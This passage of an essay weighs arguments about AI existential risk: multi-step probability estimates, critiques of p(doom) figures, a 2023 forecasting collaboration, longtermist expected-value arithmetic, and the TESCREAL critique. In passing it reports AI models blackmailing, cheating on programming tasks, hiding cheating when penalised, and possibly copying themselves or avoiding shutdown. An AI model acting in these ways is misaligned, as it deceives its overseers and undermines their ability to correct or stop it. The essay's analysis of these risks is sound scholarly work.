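4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is

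0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps in Carlsmith's calculation and raising the last to 100% gives a total of 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for any of these steps, yet the two totals differ eightfold. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and by 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to above 10%. When he asked other researchers to review his report, Thorstad's answers implied 0.00002% and Soares's more than 77%. The calculation is more useful for finding which step two people disagree about than for settling the total.

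Yudkowsky thinks this method biases the answer downwards, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each one, which multiplies to about 2%. But a candidate who clears the first hurdle has shown unexpected strength, so his chances of clearing the later ones should rise. A 50% chance at the first and 85% at each of the others gives 22%. Yudkowsky adds that people avoid probabilities close to 100% and forget routes that skip a stage.

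Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally, so he avoided the crudest form of the error, but he may have made a subtler one. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, control is probably weak, and his 40% for the next step may be too low. This objection doesn't justify a high figure, though, because an argument with several doubtful steps should yield a low probability. Multiplication lowers the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster divides into stages, so the same technique can also exaggerate the danger. If survival required six things to go right and each had an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving.

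Another difficulty, which Bates raises in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, is that the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. His best estimate was about 1.6%, but he preferred to emphasise that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. An average can mislead in such cases. If there is a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is 0.5% and a one-in-ten chance that it is 50%, the average is about 5.5%, although the risk is probably only 0.5%. Someone who has to decide now on a precaution should still use the average, since they can't tell which case they are in. The skewed distribution mainly gives them a reason to fund research that might tell them.

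### Where a number could come from

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that no published figure has a sound basis. Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are very weak evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as when astronomers use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones. There is no comparable theory of AI progress and how governments will respond to it.

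That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons contained much the same speculation as ordinary conversations about AI. A lack of data does not favour a low estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a minute chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the technology people are worried about.

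Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster can have the kind of track record that would make up for the lack of an explanation. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and overestimating rare events hardly affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who give the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. Only one event in a hundred is rare enough for their forecasts to differ, and each error barely changes the score.

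That calculation assumes an ordinary mixture of events. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 500 unrelated events and none happens, the estimates are almost certainly too high, because correct estimates would produce that result only 0.7% of the time. Such a test could reveal a general habit of exaggeration, but it couldn't show that anyone was good at estimating the risk from AI.

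Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. Smartmania describes a series of interviews in which Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda put the risk at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. The organisers found their speakers through their own contacts and acknowledged that the sample was not representative.

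Narayanan and Kapoor grant that errors could also run in the other direction, but they set these aside because people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. If they had to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI specialists. The tournament's superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which is a reason to hesitate over that choice.

Followers of the physicist David Deutsch go further and deny that such probabilities make sense. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. Deutsch builds on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), distinguishing prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy about things nobody can yet know. On this view, a p(doom) is a prophecy because both the danger from AI and the means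 of controlling it depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

Popper's argument rules out knowing what a discovery will contain, but not every estimate of whether one will come. Drug companies plan on roughly one in ten drugs entering human trials winning approval, without knowing which ones will, because they have records of thousands of earlier drugs. The Deutschian objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is therefore strongest in cases without such a record. It also counts against confident reassurance, because promising that researchers will solve alignment in time would require foreseeing new ideas.

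Readers also can't tell from a p(doom) how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides suggest a 1/3 probability of rolling a star. But we know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a confidence of just 1/6. If all three hidden sides had stars, the probability would be 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility.

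He proposes dividing an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The probability is C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 gives 25% and claims no ignorance. An expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 also gives 25% but admits to knowing almost nothing.

Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side would separate these two. Combining their answers requires more judgement, though, so the result wouldn't be objective. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4%. Lohn acknowledges this weakness and says his main aim is clearer communication.

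### Whether the case can be tested

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more basic complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the book's theory explains what AI systems do only after they have done it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they open the reply by noting that their critics say this work will destroy the world.

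The book's online supplement lists bad behaviour by recent models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", as evidence of alien drives. The Mechanize founders reply that all of this is recognisably human. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the models to seem friendly. By that reasoning, the founders argue, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might be planning to poison the office.

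The comparison is a little unfair, since we have long experience of colleagues and none of systems that could overpower us. But the essay makes the same complaint as Carlsmith, that pessimists count failures and overlook good behaviour. Yudkowsky himself explained the rule behind this complaint in a 2007 essay. Suppose someone puts the risk at 50% and thinks a new model is as likely to misbehave as not. If misbehaviour would raise the estimate to 60%, good behaviour must lower it to 40%. Good behaviour can lower the estimate by less than misbehaviour would raise it only if the person thought good behaviour was more likely.

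In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they become religious arguments. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is falsifiable in principle, since it would be proved wrong if someone built one and we survived, but no one can run that test safely. One defender replied to the Mechanize essay that some dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were very capable. That may be true, but it means that today's data cannot justify a probability as high as 95%.

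Some of the argument's premises have consequences that researchers can check now. They can observe whether models cheat when cheating is rewarded, hide it when developers penalise it, or try to avoid shutdown, and the first two have already happened. The Mechanize essay lists cheating for reward among the most plausible future risks, so the Hugging Face attack is consistent with both the essay and the defenders' view. For evidence to favour one view over the other, each side would have to say in advance what would change its mind.

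### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute asked both sides to do this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly, and described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

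At the start of the study, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

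Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. Yet participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups; most of the disagreement was about later events.

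The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median forecast of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

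One reader of the results thought an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another replied that predicting a break with the past requires a longer argument than predicting more of the same. The first point deserves some weight, though superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-term political questions. The exercise had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't measure what experts in general think. It does suggest that more discussion would not bring the estimates together.

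### What governments can do with the numbers

Ezra Karger, who helped run both exercises, defends asking for probabilities anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts, so it is better to make them explicit. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers let people check later who was right. Verbal estimates are also vaguer than they seem. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, a phrase that could mean 2% or 40%. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had written together, and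 their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People can also misread numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. That is about a thousand times the probability they would call optimistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do no harm if the risk is negligible. So it isn't quite fair to tell them, as defenders often do, that refusing to give a probability amounts to acting as if it were zero. But they also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay pointed out that this is also a forecast, with no better track record than forecasts of extinction.

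A government often needs to know only whether the risk is above some threshold. The median sceptic in the 2023 exercise put the risk at 0.12%, so even that sceptic should support a precaution that is justified at any risk above 0.1%. A long halt to AI development that is justified only above 5% would divide the panels, and the published estimates are too unreliable to settle the disagreement. Officials would have to judge the underlying arguments themselves and explain their judgement to the people who would lose out. Experts can also agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

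Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that people who give a p(doom) rarely say what they assume will be done about the danger. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure that a mission would deflect it, they could correctly put the chance of an impact near zero. Cancelling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. Someone who gives AI a low p(doom) because they expect governments to act is in the same position.

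Conditional forecasts partly avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of mass death from AI by 2100 five times higher if progress to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow, and many explained that a faster pace would leave less time to adapt. These are still guesses, but they concern something a government might influence. To act on them, the government would also need to know how much its policy would slow progress and whether developers elsewhere would slow down too.

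## The arithmetic of future lives

A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs to know how bad the disaster would be as well as how likely it is. The usual way to combine the two is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people is worth 5 lives in expectation, so by this measure it is better than saving 4 people for certain. Some defenders of the superintelligence argument also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes the totals so large that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh almost anything else a person could do.

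### Bostrom's calculation

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people. It could then hold 10^23 people at a time, so every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10^13 lives. If computers simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

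Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses hardly any of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one percent of a billion years.

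Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, used a more modest future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. If each life lasts a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, then saves

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

in expectation, or 100 million.

The multiplication is simple but relies on many assumptions. The moral ones are that a happy life that never begins is a loss, that lives matter equally whenever people live them, that value keeps adding up however many people there are, and that we should follow expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Bostrom's conclusion would still hold if some of these were weakened, for example by modestly discounting future lives. The empirical assumptions are that future lives would be worth living, that humanity would last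 the billion years if it escaped this one danger, that the population would stay large, and that somebody knows how to lower the risk. People who accept most of these assumptions are usually longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the key one.

### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad accepts the moral assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the empirical ones. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023), he uses a model by Toby Ord in which each century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

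W = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. If it does get through, it has had this century, worth v, and faces the same outlook as before, worth W. Together these are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

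f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5 centuries, so the gain is 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half a century at a risk of 2% but a twentieth of a century at 20%. So people who argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value may weaken their case by insisting that every century is very dangerous.

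More optimistic assumptions about the future help less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 centuries. If it grows with the square of the time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth 0.56 centuries. These gains are small only by astronomical standards, since a tenth of a century of human existence is like ten years of life for everyone on Earth.

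In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to Bostrom's figures. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. Bostrom's multiplication is correct for a cut in the total risk over the whole billion years, which nobody alive today controls. If the risk is 20% in every century and somebody cuts this century's risk by 10^−8, the expected gain is 50 lives instead of 100 million.

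The same paper criticises calculations that consider one danger and ignore the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In their most favourable case, an extra year of human life cost 12.5 cents, because they assumed that humanity would last a million years if it avoided such a catastrophe. If all risks together come to 20% a century and the spending affects only this century, the cost rises 2,000-fold, to $250. Thorstad estimates that the best programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell provide an extra year of life for about $100.

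The future population may also be much smaller than the Earth could support. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom's cut in risk would then save at most 300 lives, even if humanity faced no other danger. Ryan Greenblatt, in the discussion under Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, answers that low fertility is unstable, because natural selection will probably raise it again, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad points out that birth rates are also falling fast in the groups that have the most children, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitude to family size. Neither argument justifies much confidence about population a thousand years from now.

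### Whether the danger will pass

The gain of f × v depends on the risk staying the same in every century. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises humanity's chance of surviving it by two percentage points, so the gain is 0.02 × 10,000, or 200 centuries instead of 0.1. The table, which extends one in *High Risk, Low Reward*, shows how many centuries the same cut adds if the danger lasts longer or falls less.

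| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger is high now, the argument from future lives therefore works only if the danger soon falls by a very large factor and stays low. Longtermists call the period before that fall the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

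The claim that this period is unusually dangerous has some support. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which would have been almost impossible if the natural extinction risk had been even 1% a century. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that the dangers people have created since the Industrial Revolution are much larger than the natural ones. But if technology created the danger, more powerful technology could well increase it, so defenders need a reason to expect that it will reduce the danger instead.

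*High Risk, Low Reward* examines three such reasons. The first is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would make extinction thousands of times less likely. The second comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who showed in an economic model that richer societies should spend more on safety, which could eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, when each country has an incentive to let others pay for global safety. The third reason is that space settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six and the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000,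 and a small settlement on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligence.

In the comments on Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman lists other ways the danger could end. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and well-aligned AI could block hostile AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a state if it survives the next few centuries. In the example above, if the later risk had a 50% chance of falling to 0.01% and otherwise stayed at 20%, the cut would still be worth about 100 centuries. If that chance were only 1%, the cut would be worth about 2 centuries.

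Another commenter argues that survival is evidence of safety, since a civilisation that lasts 79 centuries was probably never in much danger. That is correct, but it doesn't justify the astronomical figures. If we are unsure whether the risk is 20% in every century or 1% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 0.1 centuries to the expected future in either case. Large gains come only from scenarios where the risk is high now and falls later.

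Thorstad answers the appeal to small chances by saying that uncertainty about the time of perils could still make the benefits a thousand to ten billion times smaller. He adds that a risk that falls but occasionally rises again is very different from one that stays low. For example, if every hundredth century were as dangerous as this one, the gain would fall from 200 centuries to about 10.

The argument most relevant to anyone worried about superintelligence, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote, is that AI itself could end the danger. If the first superintelligence doesn't destroy humanity, it may have enough of a head start to stop any later one that would. This would explain why the risk is high now and low afterwards. But the argument also requires people to solve alignment so well that the system stays safe for thousands of centuries, and to let it police everyone else. Someone who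 doubts that superintelligence is possible can't use this argument.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that such doubts hardly matter when the numbers are large enough. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive other dangers long enough to reach it. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by 100. But if there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 people, the expected number is 10^48, and dividing that by 100 still leaves 10^46.

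An argument of this kind can justify almost anything. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger offers a reward a quadrillion times as valuable as the wallet. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then a thousand times the value of keeping it. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger only has to promise a larger reward.

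One objection is that larger promises are less likely to be true. A reader of the blog Bentham's Bulldog observes that, in practice, expected payoffs commonly decline as the offered reward grows. The blogger replies that the probability would have to shrink at least as fast as the reward grows, and that any doubt about this restores the enormous expected value. He also appeals to a small chance of infinite value, but another reader points out that any action has some such chance. In that case, every action has infinite expected value and the calculation can't rank them.

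Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes. But a machine that has a one-in-two-million chance of killing somebody each time it runs will probably kill somebody in two million runs, and a rule that ignored the risk of each run would allow them all. A deeper difficulty arises with a series of trades, each of which multiplies a prize by a thousand and lowers the chance of winning it by 1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 of them the chance is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse one of the attractive trades or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

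Defenders also point out that a small probability can rest on good evidence. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimate that early programmes to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. The economist Philip Trammell cites donations to asteroid monitoring to argue that longtermism doesn't depend on speculative interventions. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that most longtermists prioritise AI, where nobody can measure the effect of a donation in this way.

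Yudkowsky himself answers that the probability of an AI disaster is large, so it isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts his estimate. One donor's chance of preventing the disaster could still be tiny, but so is one voter's chance of deciding an election. The donor, like the voter, contributes to an effort that could plausibly succeed, whereas Pascal's mugging relies on a small chance that a magician exists.

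### Whether missing people are a loss

The largest numbers also depend on the claim that it is a loss if possible people never exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all later lives. Others think extinction is especially bad because it would end cultures and leave human projects unfinished, but those losses don't grow with the number of people who might have lived.

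The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we should make existing people happy but that creating new happy people is morally neutral. When a couple decide against having a child, no child misses out. On a "person-affecting" view of this kind, the 10^16 possible lives add nothing to the case against extinction.

Neutrality has its own problems. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, so a defender of neutrality has to explain why misery counts against creating someone when happiness doesn't count in favour. The view is also hard to state consistently. If having a child with a good life is exactly as good as having no child, and so is having the same child with an excellent life, then the good life and the excellent life are equally good, which is false. A defender can answer that having a child and having none cannot be ranked, much as Thornley's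 agent has no preference between the egg and the album. A further problem is that policies affect who is born. A policy that left the Earth barely habitable in two centuries might harm none of the people living then, because different people would have been born without it.

The total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, has difficulties too. If 10 billion people each have a well-being of 100, the total is a trillion. If 10 trillion people have lives barely worth living, at 0.2 each, the total is two trillion, so the second world is better on this view. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers have found no theory that avoids all these problems, and giving each theory some weight may not help, because it can lead to a moral version of Pascal's mugging. With 10^16 lives at stake, even a 1% weight on the total view could let it decide everything.

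Bostrom considered what his argument would mean for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person. He called preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable in scale to poverty and disease. Such a person would also have a stronger reason to want fast progress, because people now alive will die waiting for technology that might save them. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all those deaths, which is a very large assumption, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. If all possible future lives count, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

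### If the risk is several percent

A p(doom) of several percent makes most of these disputes unnecessary. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distinguishes minimising expected deaths from protecting humanity's long-term potential, and the first aim is enough to justify reducing the risk. A 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive means 400 million expected deaths. Lowering that chance to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. GiveWell estimates that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria, so by that standard the reduction would be worth $40 billion. *High Risk, Low Reward* itself accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be worth their cost for living people alone.

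The difficult part is knowing whether $40 billion, or any other sum, would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, and counting future lives doesn't help with that. Counting them would matter more in deciding on a long halt to AI development, which could cost far more than $40 billion and would delay any medical benefits. It would also matter more to someone who put the risk at 0.001%. That is 80,000 expected deaths, fewer than malaria causes in two months, so the case for making AI the world's first priority would be much weaker if it rested on living people alone.

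## Whether the argument devalues people alive today

Counting possible future people makes extinction look overwhelmingly important, and some critics suspect that people who count this way care too little about those who already exist. Writers often combine three charges, though a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. The first is that longtermist ethics ranks present lives below possible ones. The second is that the high stakes become an excuse for serious harm now. The third is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does and makes the industry look powerful.

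### Present lives and possible ones

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, makes the charge about principle most forcefully. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres writes that for a longtermist, the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be the trillions of people never born, rather than the 8 billion deaths. Torres infers that longtermists should protect those future people even "at the cost of neglecting or harming current-day people". That wording is Torres's, so it matters how close longtermists have come to saying the same thing themselves.

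Some writers have come quite close to devaluing people alive today. In a 2019 paper on strong longtermism, Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill wrote that when we evaluate actions, we can often initially ignore their effects over the first hundred years, because short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". They dropped the passage from a later version. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst past catastrophes were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, finds it startling that he excludes the great violence of past and present from the existential threats. Bostrom was explaining how extinction differs from disasters that humanity has survived, and his sentence begins by calling those disasters tragic for the people they struck. He wasn't saying that the deaths don't matter, but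 he compared them with a total so large that they looked small.

Critics most often cite a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead argued that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving a life there probably does more for the far future. He concluded that doing so is substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country, "other things being equal". But the costs are very unequal. A charity can save a life from malaria for about $5,000, while US agencies will spend around $10 million to prevent one death, so the effects on the future would have to be about 2,000 times larger in the rich country to justify the extra spending. Beckstead was also comparing the lives' effects, not their intrinsic worth. Governments reasoned similarly when they vaccinated nurses first during the COVID-19 pandemic. But nurses got priority for their work in an emergency,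 whereas Beckstead's ranking would follow the existing distribution of wealth, which many people find repugnant even with the qualification.

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to the method as well as its results. She argues that adding up well-being from a neutral standpoint hides the political and economic structures that cause suffering, which gives wealthy donors a reason to leave those structures in place. Her objection would still apply if every longtermist gave generously to the poor.

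In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan answers that concern for future people is part of common sense. Most of the people climate change will harm haven't been born yet, and few of us think this makes pollution acceptable. Brennan also notes that large funders such as Open Philanthropy support charities for present people alongside work on the long-term future, and argues that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

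The factual disagreement explains much of the dispute but not all of it, because counting future lives can still determine what a person does when the estimated risk is tiny. The funders' mixed spending shows that they don't neglect the living, but it also suggests that they don't fully act on the principle Torres attacks. Torres's charge therefore applies to strong longtermism as a theory, and to authors who rank causes by it. How much the theory would require in practice also depends on the estimated size of the future, which Thorstad's corrections greatly reduce.

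### Eugenics and TESCREAL

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru go further in a 2024 paper. Gebru founded the research institute DAIR after Google forced her out of its AI ethics team. She and Torres use the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will transform humans or produce minds that surpass them, and often that these successors will spread through space. The paper's thesis, as summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this account, racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes persist among those building AGI, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them evade accountability.

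Some of the historical links to eugenics are real. Julian Huxley, an early advocate of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom considers the possibility that less intellectually able people will have more children, until humans evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". But Bostrom goes on to point out that IQ scores have been rising and that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it. This context makes the quotation much less alarming, but it doesn't remove the link. One of the developments Bostrom had in mind was genetic engineering that would let parents choose more intelligent children, which Torres also regards as eugenics.

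An argument's origins don't determine whether it is sound. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced statistical regression, which critics of eugenics routinely use. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) makes a similar argument from ancestry, comparing warnings about AI to religious prophecies in which a corrupt world goes through a tribulation, followed by a paradise for the saved. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old fears. But a warning about climate change can follow the same pattern and still be true.

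A movement's history can nevertheless help outsiders find its blind spots. Thelot asks who would be saved, since the people who imagine a future of abundance are mostly rich Western men, and AI systems already misidentify Black faces and screen out disabled job applicants. This is a serious question about what "aligned" AI would be aligned with, but it doesn't bear on whether a misaligned system would kill people.

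The label also groups together people who disagree about nearly everything else. Torres applies the word "TESCREAList" to anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, including Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share basic assumptions about democracy but have different programmes. Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper says, though, that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described. The paper's practical conclusion is close to MIRI's. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools for specific tasks instead of AGI, and *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) reports their argument that nobody can make a system safe when its uses are undefined.

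### The case from people now living

Defenders of the superintelligence argument have a more direct reply to the charge about principle. They say the people in danger are already alive, so worrying about the danger doesn't require a view about people who might live in a million years. Coxon complained that the companies were gambling with "our lives". In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its list of dangers runs from the entrenchment of existing inequalities, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control that could lead to human extinction.

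In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Alexander compared efforts to prevent extinction with global health charities. Counting only living people, he valued a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction at roughly $30 million. He added that nobody seriously asks for that much money to achieve so small a cut, but he gave no evidence that the money would achieve a larger one.

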